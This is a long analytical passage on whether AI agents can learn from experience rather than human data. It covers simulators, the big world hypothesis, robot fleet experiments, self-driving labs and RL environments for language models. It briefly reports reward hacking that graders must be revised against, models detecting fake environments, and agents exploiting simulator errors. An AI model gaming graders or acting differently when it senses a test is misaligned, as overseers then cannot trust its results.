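How good a simulator can be depends on what it simulates. Silver and Sutton suggest one for materials, which would let an agent search for stronger alloys by computing their tensile strength. This is plausible for many materials because physicists know the underlying laws. A body is harder to simulate because researchers don't know all the relevant mechanisms, which is why drug companies run trials. A simulated market must include competitors who change their behaviour once the agent starts trading.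 To simulate the user of a health assistant, developers would need a program that predicts how a tired person reacts to being told to go to the gym. Using a language model for this would bring human data back into the training of an agent meant to do without it.

Small errors also accumulate. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it gets a sequence of 100 steps entirely right 37% of the time and a sequence of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. An agent doesn't need every detail to be right, but it will tend to favour plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes, because those plans look better in the simulator than they are.

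Supporters of learned simulators expect them to improve. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) describes a future "general world simulator" where robots could practise safely at great speed and then act in reality without further training. It also describes a simulator that combines physics, society and emotion, but only as a hope for what may follow once researchers have solved a series of other problems.

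*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that perfect simulators are too expensive to build for most real problems, so agents will have to train in simulators learned from data. How far that can go depends on which of two ideas is right. According to the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, different AI models converge on the same internal picture of reality as they improve. If so, a good enough learned simulator would approach the real process, and an agent trained in it would work in the real world straight away. The big world hypothesis, which Sutton defends, predicts instead that the agent would have to keep learning. Researchers could test this by releasing two copies of an agent from the same simulator, freezing one, letting the other continue to learn, and comparing them after a year. If the frozen copy kept up, that would be strong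 evidence against Sutton's view.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Sutton stated the hypothesis in 2024, arguing that in many decision-making problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They argue that faster computers would not close the gap, because those computers are also part of the world and make it more complex. A trader who buys a better machine faces other traders who have done the same.

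An agent much smaller than its world can't store everything about it, so it must choose what to remember. The best choice changes as the agent moves from one part of the world to another. A health assistant with limited memory should know a great deal about its user's bad knee while she is training for a race, but could forget some of that once she takes up swimming. On this view, an agent has to keep learning, because a fixed set of weights, however good, performs worse as circumstances change.

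*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) tries to turn this into an experiment. It uses Rule 110, a program that updates an endless row of cells, each either on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, yet the rule can in principle carry out any computation. The agent sees a small stretch of cells and has to predict what comes next, while cells outside its view keep affecting those inside it. Larger networks made better predictions, as the hypothesis requires. Agents also had to keep learning to do well, but some learning algorithms gradually lost the ability to learn, a known weakness of neural networks called loss of plasticity.

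The experiment shows that an environment can have the properties Javed and Sutton describe, but its designers chose the environment for those properties, so the result doesn't show how much of the real world has them. The experiment also complicates the case against simulators, because Rule 110 can be stated in one sentence, yet no agent can exhaust the world it produces. A simulator can therefore be "big" in Sutton's sense and still teach an agent nothing useful about hospitals or customers, because it need not resemble them.

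Larger agents may have the same problem. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that an agent is limited, whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment it is learning about. If the argument holds, more computing power would improve an agent, but the agent would always need to keep learning.

Sutton used the hypothesis against language models in his conversation with Patel. He said people become useful at a job by encountering their particular part of the world, including the people they work with and what those people like. Nobody could have taught them all this in advance. The same argument applies to simulators, whose builders also have to decide in advance what to include. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed, who now run Oak Lab together, argue that synthetic data is "a big mistake".

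Silver's Ineffable Intelligence still plans to train its agents in simulations. The 2025 essay is compatible with both plans because its definition of experience doesn't require a real environment. That shared definition concealed that Silver and Sutton had different complaints about the present approach. Silver's main concern is where knowledge comes from. Physics World reports that he told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that giving an AI the knowledge people already have doesn't answer "the deepest question", which is how it can learn for itself. An agent that discovers everything in a simulator meets this concern. Sutton also objects to learning that stops and to trying to build the world into a machine beforehand, which engineers do when they design a simulator.

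The two plans could still converge. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes agents that would use world models and keep adapting to their environment for months or years. Sutton also wants agents to have such models, as long as they learn them from the real world and keep correcting them. The two disagree about whether the first few years of learning should happen in simulation or in the real world. Silver's position is harder to defend, since he and Sutton wrote that earlier agents never left the simulator, and a larger simulator is not obviously a different kind of thing. His engineering problem is easier, though, because an agent at Oak Lab has to learn in real time.

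### Whether an agent can start without human data

If good rewards are scarce and simulators are poor, developers need another source of early knowledge, and human text is the obvious candidate. Karpathy makes this case with a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes of birth because evolution has already shaped its brain. If it had to learn by moving its muscles at random and waiting for rewards, it would die before it learned to run. Karpathy argues that AI developers need a substitute for evolution, since nobody can repeat it, and he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution".

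In *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview with Patel, Karpathy described working at OpenAI on Universe, an early project to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys at random and almost never got a reward, so they learned next to nothing. Developers now train computer-using agents successfully, but they start from a language model. The comparison is informal because computers and methods have also improved since then, but AlphaStar's developers also failed to get far without human replays.

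Patel pointed out a weakness in the zebra argument. He estimated that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take about 4,000 times as much space. Evolution must therefore have passed on mainly a way of learning, and very little knowledge. Karpathy accepted that there must be some "miraculous compression". He added that pretraining both gives a model knowledge and makes it intelligent, and that the knowledge may be holding models back. He would like to strip most of it out and keep a small "cognitive core" that looks facts up. His position is closer to Sutton's than it first appears, because he wants human data mainly to give models the ability to learn.

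Sutton rejected Patel's proposal that pretraining gives a model a *prior*, a set of initial beliefs that lets it get some answers right so that RL has something to reinforce. He replied that a prior has to be a first guess at some truth, and a language model has no truth to be right about. It learns to predict what a person would say next, but an agent needs to predict what will happen. He also argued that unexpected events don't surprise the model, in the sense of changing its weights. Patel answered that predicting the next token and correcting the error is that kind of surprise. Sutton responded that the next token is the model's own action, so predicting it isn't predicting how the world will respond.

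Sutton is right that pretraining text doesn't record the consequences of the model's own actions. But much of it records the consequences of other people's actions, in lab reports, repair manuals and accounts of failed companies, and predicting those accounts well takes some understanding of cause and effect. His argument about truth also no longer holds once RL begins. He told Patel that people can provide prior knowledge in RL because the reward makes it possible to check that knowledge. When a pretrained model goes on to learn from rewards, its prior knowledge can be checked in the same way.

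Sutton's remaining argument is historical. He conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", because researchers become attached to it and lose to people with methods that scale. He called this explanation speculation. AlphaGo Zero fits the pattern, but AlphaStar so far doesn't. By the time he spoke to Sequoia in 2026, Sutton had softened his position.

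They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel said that children learn by imitation, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but considered such learning a thin layer on top of trial and error, which people share with squirrels. Even if Sutton is right about biology, that layer contains most of medicine, law and engineering, work that developers want AI to do. *Experience Is More Than Reward* similarly criticizes the 2025 essay for neglecting learning from others through language.

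In a 2016 conference talk, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, compared intelligence to a cake in which learning by prediction is the bulk and RL only the cherry on top. He argued that RL gives a machine too few bits of information per episode. He wants machines to learn how the world works by watching it instead, with language playing a much smaller part.

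Sutton told Patel, "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." He would presumably say the same to LeCun. In Sutton's design, the world model learns from everything the agent senses, of which the reward is a small but crucial part. He and LeCun agree that agents should learn mostly through prediction, but they differ over whether an agent has to act to get its data. An experiment could test this with two robots given the same computing power. One would watch a thousand hours of kitchen video before it touched anything, and the other would learn only from its own practice. If LeCun is right, the robot that watched the video will need far fewer attempts to learn to cook.

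Ineffable is about to test whether an agent can learn without human text, a question on which Karpathy and Silver disagree. Karpathy's argument implies that an agent with no pretraining will learn almost nothing about open-ended tasks at any affordable cost. He will have been wrong if Ineffable's agent learns to run a website or repair an unfamiliar program without having read human text or imitated anyone. Failure would be harder to interpret, since Silver could blame the simulator. A fair test would give a pretrained agent the same simulator and the same number of attempts, then increase the attempts for both. If Sutton's reading of history is right, the agent without human data will eventually overtake the other, as AlphaGo Zero overtook the network that imitated amateurs.

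## Experiments outside the simulator

Robots offer the most direct test of the claim that learning from experience can work outside a simulator. A robot has to cope with friction, worn joints and cloth that falls differently each time, and after a mistake it usually can't return to the start by itself. In two recent projects, one American and one Chinese, robots learned from their own attempts at real tasks, and researchers recorded much of the help that people gave them.

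### Laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes

The robotics company Physical Intelligence built π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements of a robot's two arms. The model learned from human data before it practised anything (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025). The researchers started from Google's Gemma 3, a language model that also reads images, trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then showed it demonstrations of each task.

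During practice, a person recorded whether each attempt succeeded. The reward was −1 for every time step until the robot finished, 0 for success and a large penalty for failure, so a fast success scored best. A second network, the value function, learned from these records to estimate how many steps remained. Suppose it estimates 1,000 steps, and one second (50 steps) later it estimates 900. The robot spent 50 steps and came 100 steps closer to finishing, so that second gained

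1,000 − 900 − 50 = 50 steps.

For most tasks, Amin and colleagues labelled roughly the best 40% of the robot's movements "positive" and the rest "negative", then trained the model to produce each kind when given its label. When the robot is working, the model always gets the positive label, so it can learn from failed attempts without repeating them. The method also turns a single verdict at the end of an attempt into a separate score for every moment of it. The value function helped here, although developers of language models have had less success with this older tool.

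The table shows how much the robots practised after the demonstrations. The paper does not give total hours, so the hours in the table are upper bounds, assuming that no attempt ran past its time limit of 200 to 600 seconds.

| Task | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with human corrections | Robot-hours, at most | Change through practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 33 | 50% more items an hour |
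| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 | 287 | 102 | Over twice as many items an hour, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | 47 | Over twice as many drinks an hour, failures about halved |
| Cardboard boxes in a factory | 1,200 | 720 | 320 | Twice as many boxes an hour |

Each robot-hour figure is the number of attempts multiplied by the task's time limit. The figures total about 500 hours, compared with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so nearly all of the model's training data still came from humans. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

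The T-shirt task is the best evidence for experience, because nobody corrected the robot during practice. By then it moved almost as fast as the people who had demonstrated the task, and they found it hard to step in with anything better. The evidence from a stricter T-shirt test, in which the collar had to be centred and facing up, is murkier. The robot reached 97% success, and Amin and colleagues write in the main text that it learned without any corrections, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The appendix also describes the 600 uncorrected attempts in each round of the box task as human demonstrations. (The table follows the main text.)

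Practice made the robots reliable enough to make espresso for 13 hours straight and to fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. People still judged the attempts and reset the scene. New solutions could come only from randomness in the model's movements and from human interventions, so the robots mostly became faster and steadier at what people had shown them. Silver and Sutton expect agents to discover strategies that "might never occur to a human", but these tasks provide no example of one.

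### Ninety-six robots for a day

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, tried to do without human corrections in the last stage of training. They ran up to 96 of AgiBot's two-armed robots at once. Imitating demonstrations first brought the model's average success rate across five tasks to 36.3%. People then took over whenever a robot went wrong, and training on those corrections raised the average to 81.0%. In the last stage, the robots acted alone while people marked each attempt as a success or a failure, watched for danger and reset the scene, and the average rose to 97.3%.

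| Task | Robots practising | Success before they practised alone | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting a phone away | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Each figure comes from 120 trials on two robots that supplied no training data, so the gains did not depend on quirks of the training robots.

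The model imitated only successful attempts. When an attempt failed, a search used up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end to find the most similar moments in the fleet's successes. The model then trained on those moments more often. A robot that fumbled a charger could benefit from what another robot had done right in nearly the same position.

That selection made a large difference. With 16 robots packing phones, the full method reached 86.7%, but training on all successes equally lowered the model's score from 79.2% to 64.2%. Fleets of eight robots also ended up worse than they started on two of the tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets collected too few successes to cover the situations in which robots failed. An agent can evidently get worse by learning from its own experience, so more interaction does not always help.

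The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 and produced 9,834 attempts in about 660 robot-hours. Something broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. All the robots stopped for an hour at noon while the operators had lunch.

The robots also did better than people who controlled the same machines remotely, by 16.7 percentage points on average. Remote control is clumsy, so this doesn't mean they packed phones better than people would by hand. The tests counted an attempt as a failure if the robot skipped a prescribed step or changed the order, so a robot that had found a quicker way to pack a box would have scored worse. The reward still included a human judgement about method as well as outcome.

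As in a game, the tasks in both projects were short, success or failure was judged within minutes, and someone reset the scene afterwards. The physics was real, and the improvement carried over to other robots or to a new home, but neither project tested the long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton describe, in which the consequences of one action affect the next month.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

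Silver and Sutton predict that agents will design and run experiments in materials science, medicine and hardware design. A *self-driving laboratory* works this way on a small scale. A program proposes a recipe, robots make and measure the sample, and the program uses the result to choose the next recipe.

In the older design, a small statistical model predicts the result of each untried recipe and how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose, with invented numbers, it predicts a strength of 50, give or take 2, for recipe A and 47, give or take 8, for recipe B. A program that adds the uncertainty to the estimate scores A at 52 and B at 55, so it tests B. Even if B turns out to be weak, the model learns more from that test than it would have from testing A. The model updates after every batch and learns almost entirely from the laboratory's own results, but it covers only one property of one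 family of materials.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose first results were published in 2023, learned from both human data and its own experiments. It took its first recipes from models trained on published papers and used its failed attempts to choose later ones. Other chemists disputed whether the materials it made were new. A reward from a physical instrument can therefore still depend on how someone interprets the measurement.

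In a newer design, a language model reads the results and proposes the next batch of experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced such a system in 2026, in which GPT-5 chose mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them. The results enter the model's context while its weights stay the same, so the model learns under the 2025 essay's broad definition but not under Sutton's later one. In a later project on a related protein, a model that had learned from the results by updating its weights should need fewer experiments, while one that had only read them would need someone to supply them again.

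### Practising inside a learned simulator

An agent could avoid slow real trials by practising inside a world model trained on video. Such a model takes recent images and an action, such as "move left", and generates the next image. Repeating this many times a second produces an environment an agent can act in, although nobody has written its rules. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates such worlds from a written description, and DeepMind has tested SIMA 2, an agent that plays three-dimensional video games, inside them. Dreamer 4, another DeepMind system from 2025, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising only in its own model of the game, though it rarely found them.

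These learned simulators can give an agent unlimited practice, but in a world reconstructed mostly from human data. Dreamer 4's model learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, and other video shows what people chose to film. SIMA 2 also learned from human players before it practised alone.

A world model trained on video makes errors largely because of what the video leaves out. A camera doesn't record force, and it shows weight and friction only through their effects. Most recordings show people who are good at the task, so the model has little basis for predicting what happens when a robot grips a plate by the wrong edge, as an inexperienced agent often will. The model may also lose track of things outside the picture, and Genie 3 can keep a world consistent for only a few minutes.

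Genie 3, SIMA 2 and Dreamer 4 operated only on screen, so they can't show whether skills transfer to physical objects. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. A robot model first imitated demonstrations, then trained by RL with feedback from a world model, which made its actions better match the visual outcomes it had predicted. Its average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, while the best competing model reached 61.4%. Successful attempts also became faster, partly because the robot hesitated less.

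In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed objected to simulators built by engineers because they improve only after someone notices a problem. He described the simulators behind self-driving cars this way. Some of these cars' driving policies also learn by self-play. Sutton added that he knew of no system that learns a model and then plans with it, but allowed that there might be one. MuZero does this, at least in games. Javed narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered for itself.

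### Learning from one stream

Both robot projects trained on stored data, whereas Sutton wants agents to learn from a single stream without storing it. After each round of practice, Physical Intelligence went back to the pretrained model and retrained it on all the data for the task, which helped to avoid drift. The AgiBot fleet kept a store of recent successes and learned from batches of 1,024 examples. An agent that learned Sutton's way would have neither the retraining nor the stored batches as a safeguard.

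A network with a single weight shows the danger. Suppose it predicts w·x from an input x, and its prediction is off by e. The usual rule changes w by α·e·x, where α is the learning rate, which leaves an error on the same example of

(1 − αx²) · e.

With a step size of α = 0.1 and an input of x = 1, an update shrinks the error e by a tenth. With an unusual input of x = 5, the error becomes −1.5e, so the update overshoots and makes the prediction worse. In a batch, hundreds of ordinary examples dilute the effect of the unusual one, but in a stream the network gets the full update.

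Reinforcement learning adds two more problems. Temporal difference learning uses the network's own estimates as targets, so one bad update distorts the targets that follow. Successive observations also resemble one another, so a robot that folds shirts for an hour receives an hour of updates about shirts, which can overwrite what it learned about making espresso.

Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, in a 2024 paper that Silver and Sutton cite, showed that deep RL can learn from a stream without storing data. Their main changes were to limit the size of each update, which prevents the overshooting in the example above, and to rescale observations and rewards. In Atari games and with simulated robots, their agents learned about as well as comparable agents that replayed stored data.

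A network that keeps learning can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn, as some did in the Rule 110 experiment. Ordinary training randomizes the weights only once, at the start, and Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the variety this provides eventually runs out. Continual backpropagation, which he and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps replacing a few little-used units with new ones that have random weights. Ordinary training then determines which of the new units become useful. In their experiments with image collections and a simulated walking robot, networks gradually lost their ability to learn under ordinary training but kept it under the new method.

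This evidence concerns losing the ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting. A network could learn every new task quickly and still lose the old ones. To address forgetting, Sutton's Oak design gives each weight its own learning speed, so a new example barely changes most weights. Javed doubts that developers could simply add these learning speeds to an existing language model, because a network has to learn them while it acquires its knowledge, so developers would need to train a new model from scratch.

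### How many trials fit in a year

An agent that runs one experiment a day completes 365 in a year, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. The table shows how long an agent working every day of the year would take to reach 4.9 million trials at different rates.

| Source of trials | Trials a day | Time to reach 4.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment a day | 1 | 13,400 years |
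| A laboratory testing 96 samples a day | 96 | 140 years |
| The 96-robot fleet | 9,834 | 1.4 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 million | 3 days |

At the fleet's rate, matching the hundred million proofs that Silver and Sutton attribute to AlphaProof would take 28 years. But pretraining greatly reduces the number of trials a physical agent needs, so it doesn't have to match a game-playing one. In 2018 Google's QT-Opt system, which had no large pretrained model to start from, learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real attempts, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review. The espresso robots practised 843 times. The tasks and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but human data is clearly more valuable when trials are slow. An agent that skips pretraining needs millions of trials, which is a good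 reason for Ineffable to start in simulation.

More robots can shorten the wait, but only up to a point. Suppose a chemist can run 1,000 trials, and the quality of random variations on a recipe follows a bell curve. If she runs all 1,000 at once, the best will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If she runs ten rounds of 100, each varying the best recipe from the round before, she gains about 2.5 standard deviations per round and could finish as much as 25 above the original average. This assumes exact measurements and equal room for improvement in every round. A bigger laboratory can run more trials in each round, but the number of rounds depends on how long results take to arrive, and extra laboratories can't shorten a two-year drug trial to a month.

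### The physical brake on self-improvement

Silver and Sutton count their "natural brake" on AI self-improvement as a safety benefit. In the same part of the essay, they predict that agents will develop new materials and drugs at an unprecedented pace. Both claims can be true, because research could go much faster than today and still have to wait for clinical trials.

Improving an AI system requires few physical experiments. Developers write code, choose data, and train and test models, all on computers. DiscoRL, for example, got its results as fast as computers could run its simulated games. AI research also relies most on coding and mathematics, where results can be checked quickly and exactly. The time that physical experiments take therefore does least to slow improvements in AI itself, the kind of progress that Silver and Sutton hope it will slow.

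Some delays remain, because a large training run takes months and faster progress eventually needs more chips, power stations and data centres, which people have to build. Sutton estimated for Sequoia Capital that computers improve about a hundredfold in ten years. These delays would matter little for a long time if better algorithms could keep raising performance on existing chips, but if the algorithms soon reached the limits of the hardware, construction would determine how fast progress was. The Era of Experience doesn't discuss which is more likely.

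How much the wait for real-world results slows learning also depends on which version of the thesis succeeds. An Oak Lab agent, which learns in real time, would face this delay for as long as it ran, even if it shared what it learned with its copies. An agent trained in Ineffable's simulations would avoid the delay until it had to deal with something the simulator got wrong. The delay would hardly slow software agents, because millions of users can supply outcomes every day. It would slow an agent learning to develop drugs far more than one learning to break into computers, where an attempt succeeds or fails within seconds.

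## Observation: how language-model developers use experience

Software agents avoid most of the delays that slow robots and laboratories, since a program can attempt thousands of tasks overnight. If the transition Silver and Sutton forecast is under way anywhere, it should appear first at the companies that build language models. They have made RL a large part of training, but their models still start from human text, and people still write most of the tasks.

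### The present recipe

A developer first pretrains a model on trillions of tokens of mostly human text. The developer then trains it on selected examples of the work it should do, such as a bug report followed by the edits that fixed it. The last stage is RL, in which the model attempts a task many times inside an *environment*, which is software it can act in. A *grader* scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

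The present wave began with o1, which OpenAI made by applying RL to its language model GPT-4o, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since widened the range of tasks, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter.

A typical coding environment contains a copy of a software project as it stood before someone fixed a bug. The model can read files, run commands and edit the code. The grader then runs the project's tests and checks that those the bug had broken now pass and the others still pass. Other environments imitate websites and office software. In a copy of Excel, for example, the model might have to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. One supplier expected the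 market for office tasks of this kind to "explode", while another interviewee thought the market for mathematics tasks might be shrinking.

A developer can also skip pretraining by starting from someone else's model. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, did this for its model Composer, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cursor's own account, *Composer*, describes training the model with RL on real software problems in large codebases, using the same kind of search and editing tools as the finished product. Federico Cassano of Cursor told Sequoia that the training environments have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

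### What developers spend on it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they divide their computing between pretraining and RL, so any figure for RL's share is an outsider's estimate. Developers of open models have disclosed more. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000, or 0.2% of the total, for all later training.

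A year later, pretraining still took most of the GPU-hours for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, but *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the later stages took about nine days and a "non-trivial share" of the total. The developers say that theory offers little guidance on these stages, so they ran each one several times with different settings. Choosing a learning rate for supervised training alone took four groups of 256 GPUs 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours.

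Experiments like these account for much of the spending. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* implies that even a full breakdown of a finished model's training would leave out most of what its developer spent on research computing. RL's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in arithmetic or chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes that chips perform 15–35% of their maximum arithmetic during pretraining but only 5–20% during RL, because generating attempts uses them less efficiently. At the middle of each range, the same amount of arithmetic takes twice as many chip-hours in RL, so RL's share of the cost is larger than its share of the arithmetic.

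SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that spending on RL was still generally small, but by 2026 at least one developer seems to have gone much further. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor increased RL twentyfold on the same base model for Composer 1.5, using more computing power on RL than had gone into pretraining that model. The post makes the same claim about leading developers in general, but they have not released the figures needed to support it. Cursor is also an unusual case, since it improves a model for one kind of work and did not have to pay for a frontier-sized pretraining run.

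Ord notes in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4 and another tenfold for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired that model. Developers have since put much of their effort into RL on existing pretrained models, though the size of this shift is less clear than its direction.

Spending on environments has grown from a low base. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. For comparison, they cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Anthropic is smaller, but they still expect it to spend far more on computing than on environments.

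### The people behind an environment

More than 35 companies now sell RL environments, according to SemiAnalysis. Firms that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Mercor and Surge, have joined them. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can quickly find many task writers. The prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews, except the price of a basic website copy, which comes from SemiAnalysis.

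| Item | What people do | Typical price |
|---|---|---|
| Basic copy of a website | Developers rebuild its pages and buttons | $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product, such as Slack | Developers also reproduce its behaviour in detail | About $300,000 |
| One task | An expert writes the request and a way to grade the result | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |

At $200 to $2,000 per task, a billion dollars spent only on tasks would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. DeepMind collected about a million human-written problems to train AlphaProof, so the industry may be approaching a similar number of tasks for office work and software, though each of these costs far more to make.

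People also have to adjust the difficulty, since a model learns nothing from a task on which all its attempts fail or all succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts will all fail about 27% of the time (0.98⁶⁴). If the model never succeeds, a second expert may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, developers may replace the task with a harder one.

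When no test can check a piece of work, such as a set of slides, a language model may grade it against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. People usually write the rubric, and the model grades the slides before anyone has presented them, so its score is closer to a human prejudgement than to a grounded reward. A software test is better grounded because the code has to run, but people still choose what to test. One researcher pointed out that, among the many solutions that pass the tests, some are much better engineered than others.

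The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts is easier than supervising them. Developers have to make sure that contractors check their work and don't hand the task to a language model. They also have to revise graders many times to prevent reward hacking.

This labour goes a long way, however. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of training on one task by assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

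64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480.

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize, which sells environments, uses this total to argue that expensive tasks are worth buying. With 16 attempts, the number that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the total would be $600. On Mechanize's assumptions, the model generates 160 million tokens in its attempts at one task, while the request and grader might take up a few thousand. Measured in tokens, nearly all the data in this stage is experience, even though people decided what the model should practise.

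### Does the skill carry over?

Silver and Sutton expect experience to produce abilities that apply far beyond problems with exact answers. There is little public evidence of this from language models. SemiAnalysis reports that o1 improved on GPT-4o mostly in fields with verifiable rewards. It also reports that OpenAI's later model o3 could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in and reasoning about what it found, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. A photograph's location has a right answer, though, so this example shows a model extending its skill to another checkable task.

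DeepSeek's published results come closer to testing whether training helps with tasks whose answers can't be checked. During R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, before any training with a learned preference model, its score on contest mathematics rose by 15 points while its score on open-ended requests fell by about 4. One model can't settle the question, and the drop is small, but R1's open-ended answers did not improve along with its mathematics.

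Environment sellers seem to hold a similar view. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that the skill transfers less well to other abilities. If skills transferred freely, a developer could train on cheap mathematics problems and would have little reason to pay for a copy of Slack. Companies keep buying environments for one kind of office work after another, which is indirect evidence that they don't expect such transfer soon.

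### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

A model that improves through RL may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once is

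1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Given 256 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem at least once. RL then raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but its average chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 99.4% to 50%. The model has become much better in ordinary use, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

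Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using open models that mostly had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before RL than after it when given 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

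To check whether lucky guesses explained the result, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25. It also assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did increase the number of problems the model could solve. This evidence suggests that RL made the model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

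The two measures differ in practical value, however. Having 128 attempts helps only if someone can recognise the right one, so a user with no way to check the answers would much rather have a model that is usually right the first time.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a clear counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old online game, in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Because the language was new, no model could have seen its programs during pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle of one kind in 128 attempts, and it learned nothing from ordinary RL because it never received a reward. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model still solved fewer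 than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

RL can therefore teach a model to do a task that it failed in every sampled attempt, at least when the designers provide smaller rewards along the way. On separate tasks involving programs that simulate bouncing balls, the trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills, but did poorly when a problem required a different kind of strategy. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark of mathematics problems, also found large gains on skills that models had practised through RL and almost none on problems that needed a new approach.

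Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked on problems that a model fails on every attempt. In each of three rounds, they identified 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to them, and then resumed RL. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the pretrained models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The improvement supports Yue and colleagues at least as much as it contradicts them, since the new ideas may have come from the teacher, even though the teacher supplied very few examples.

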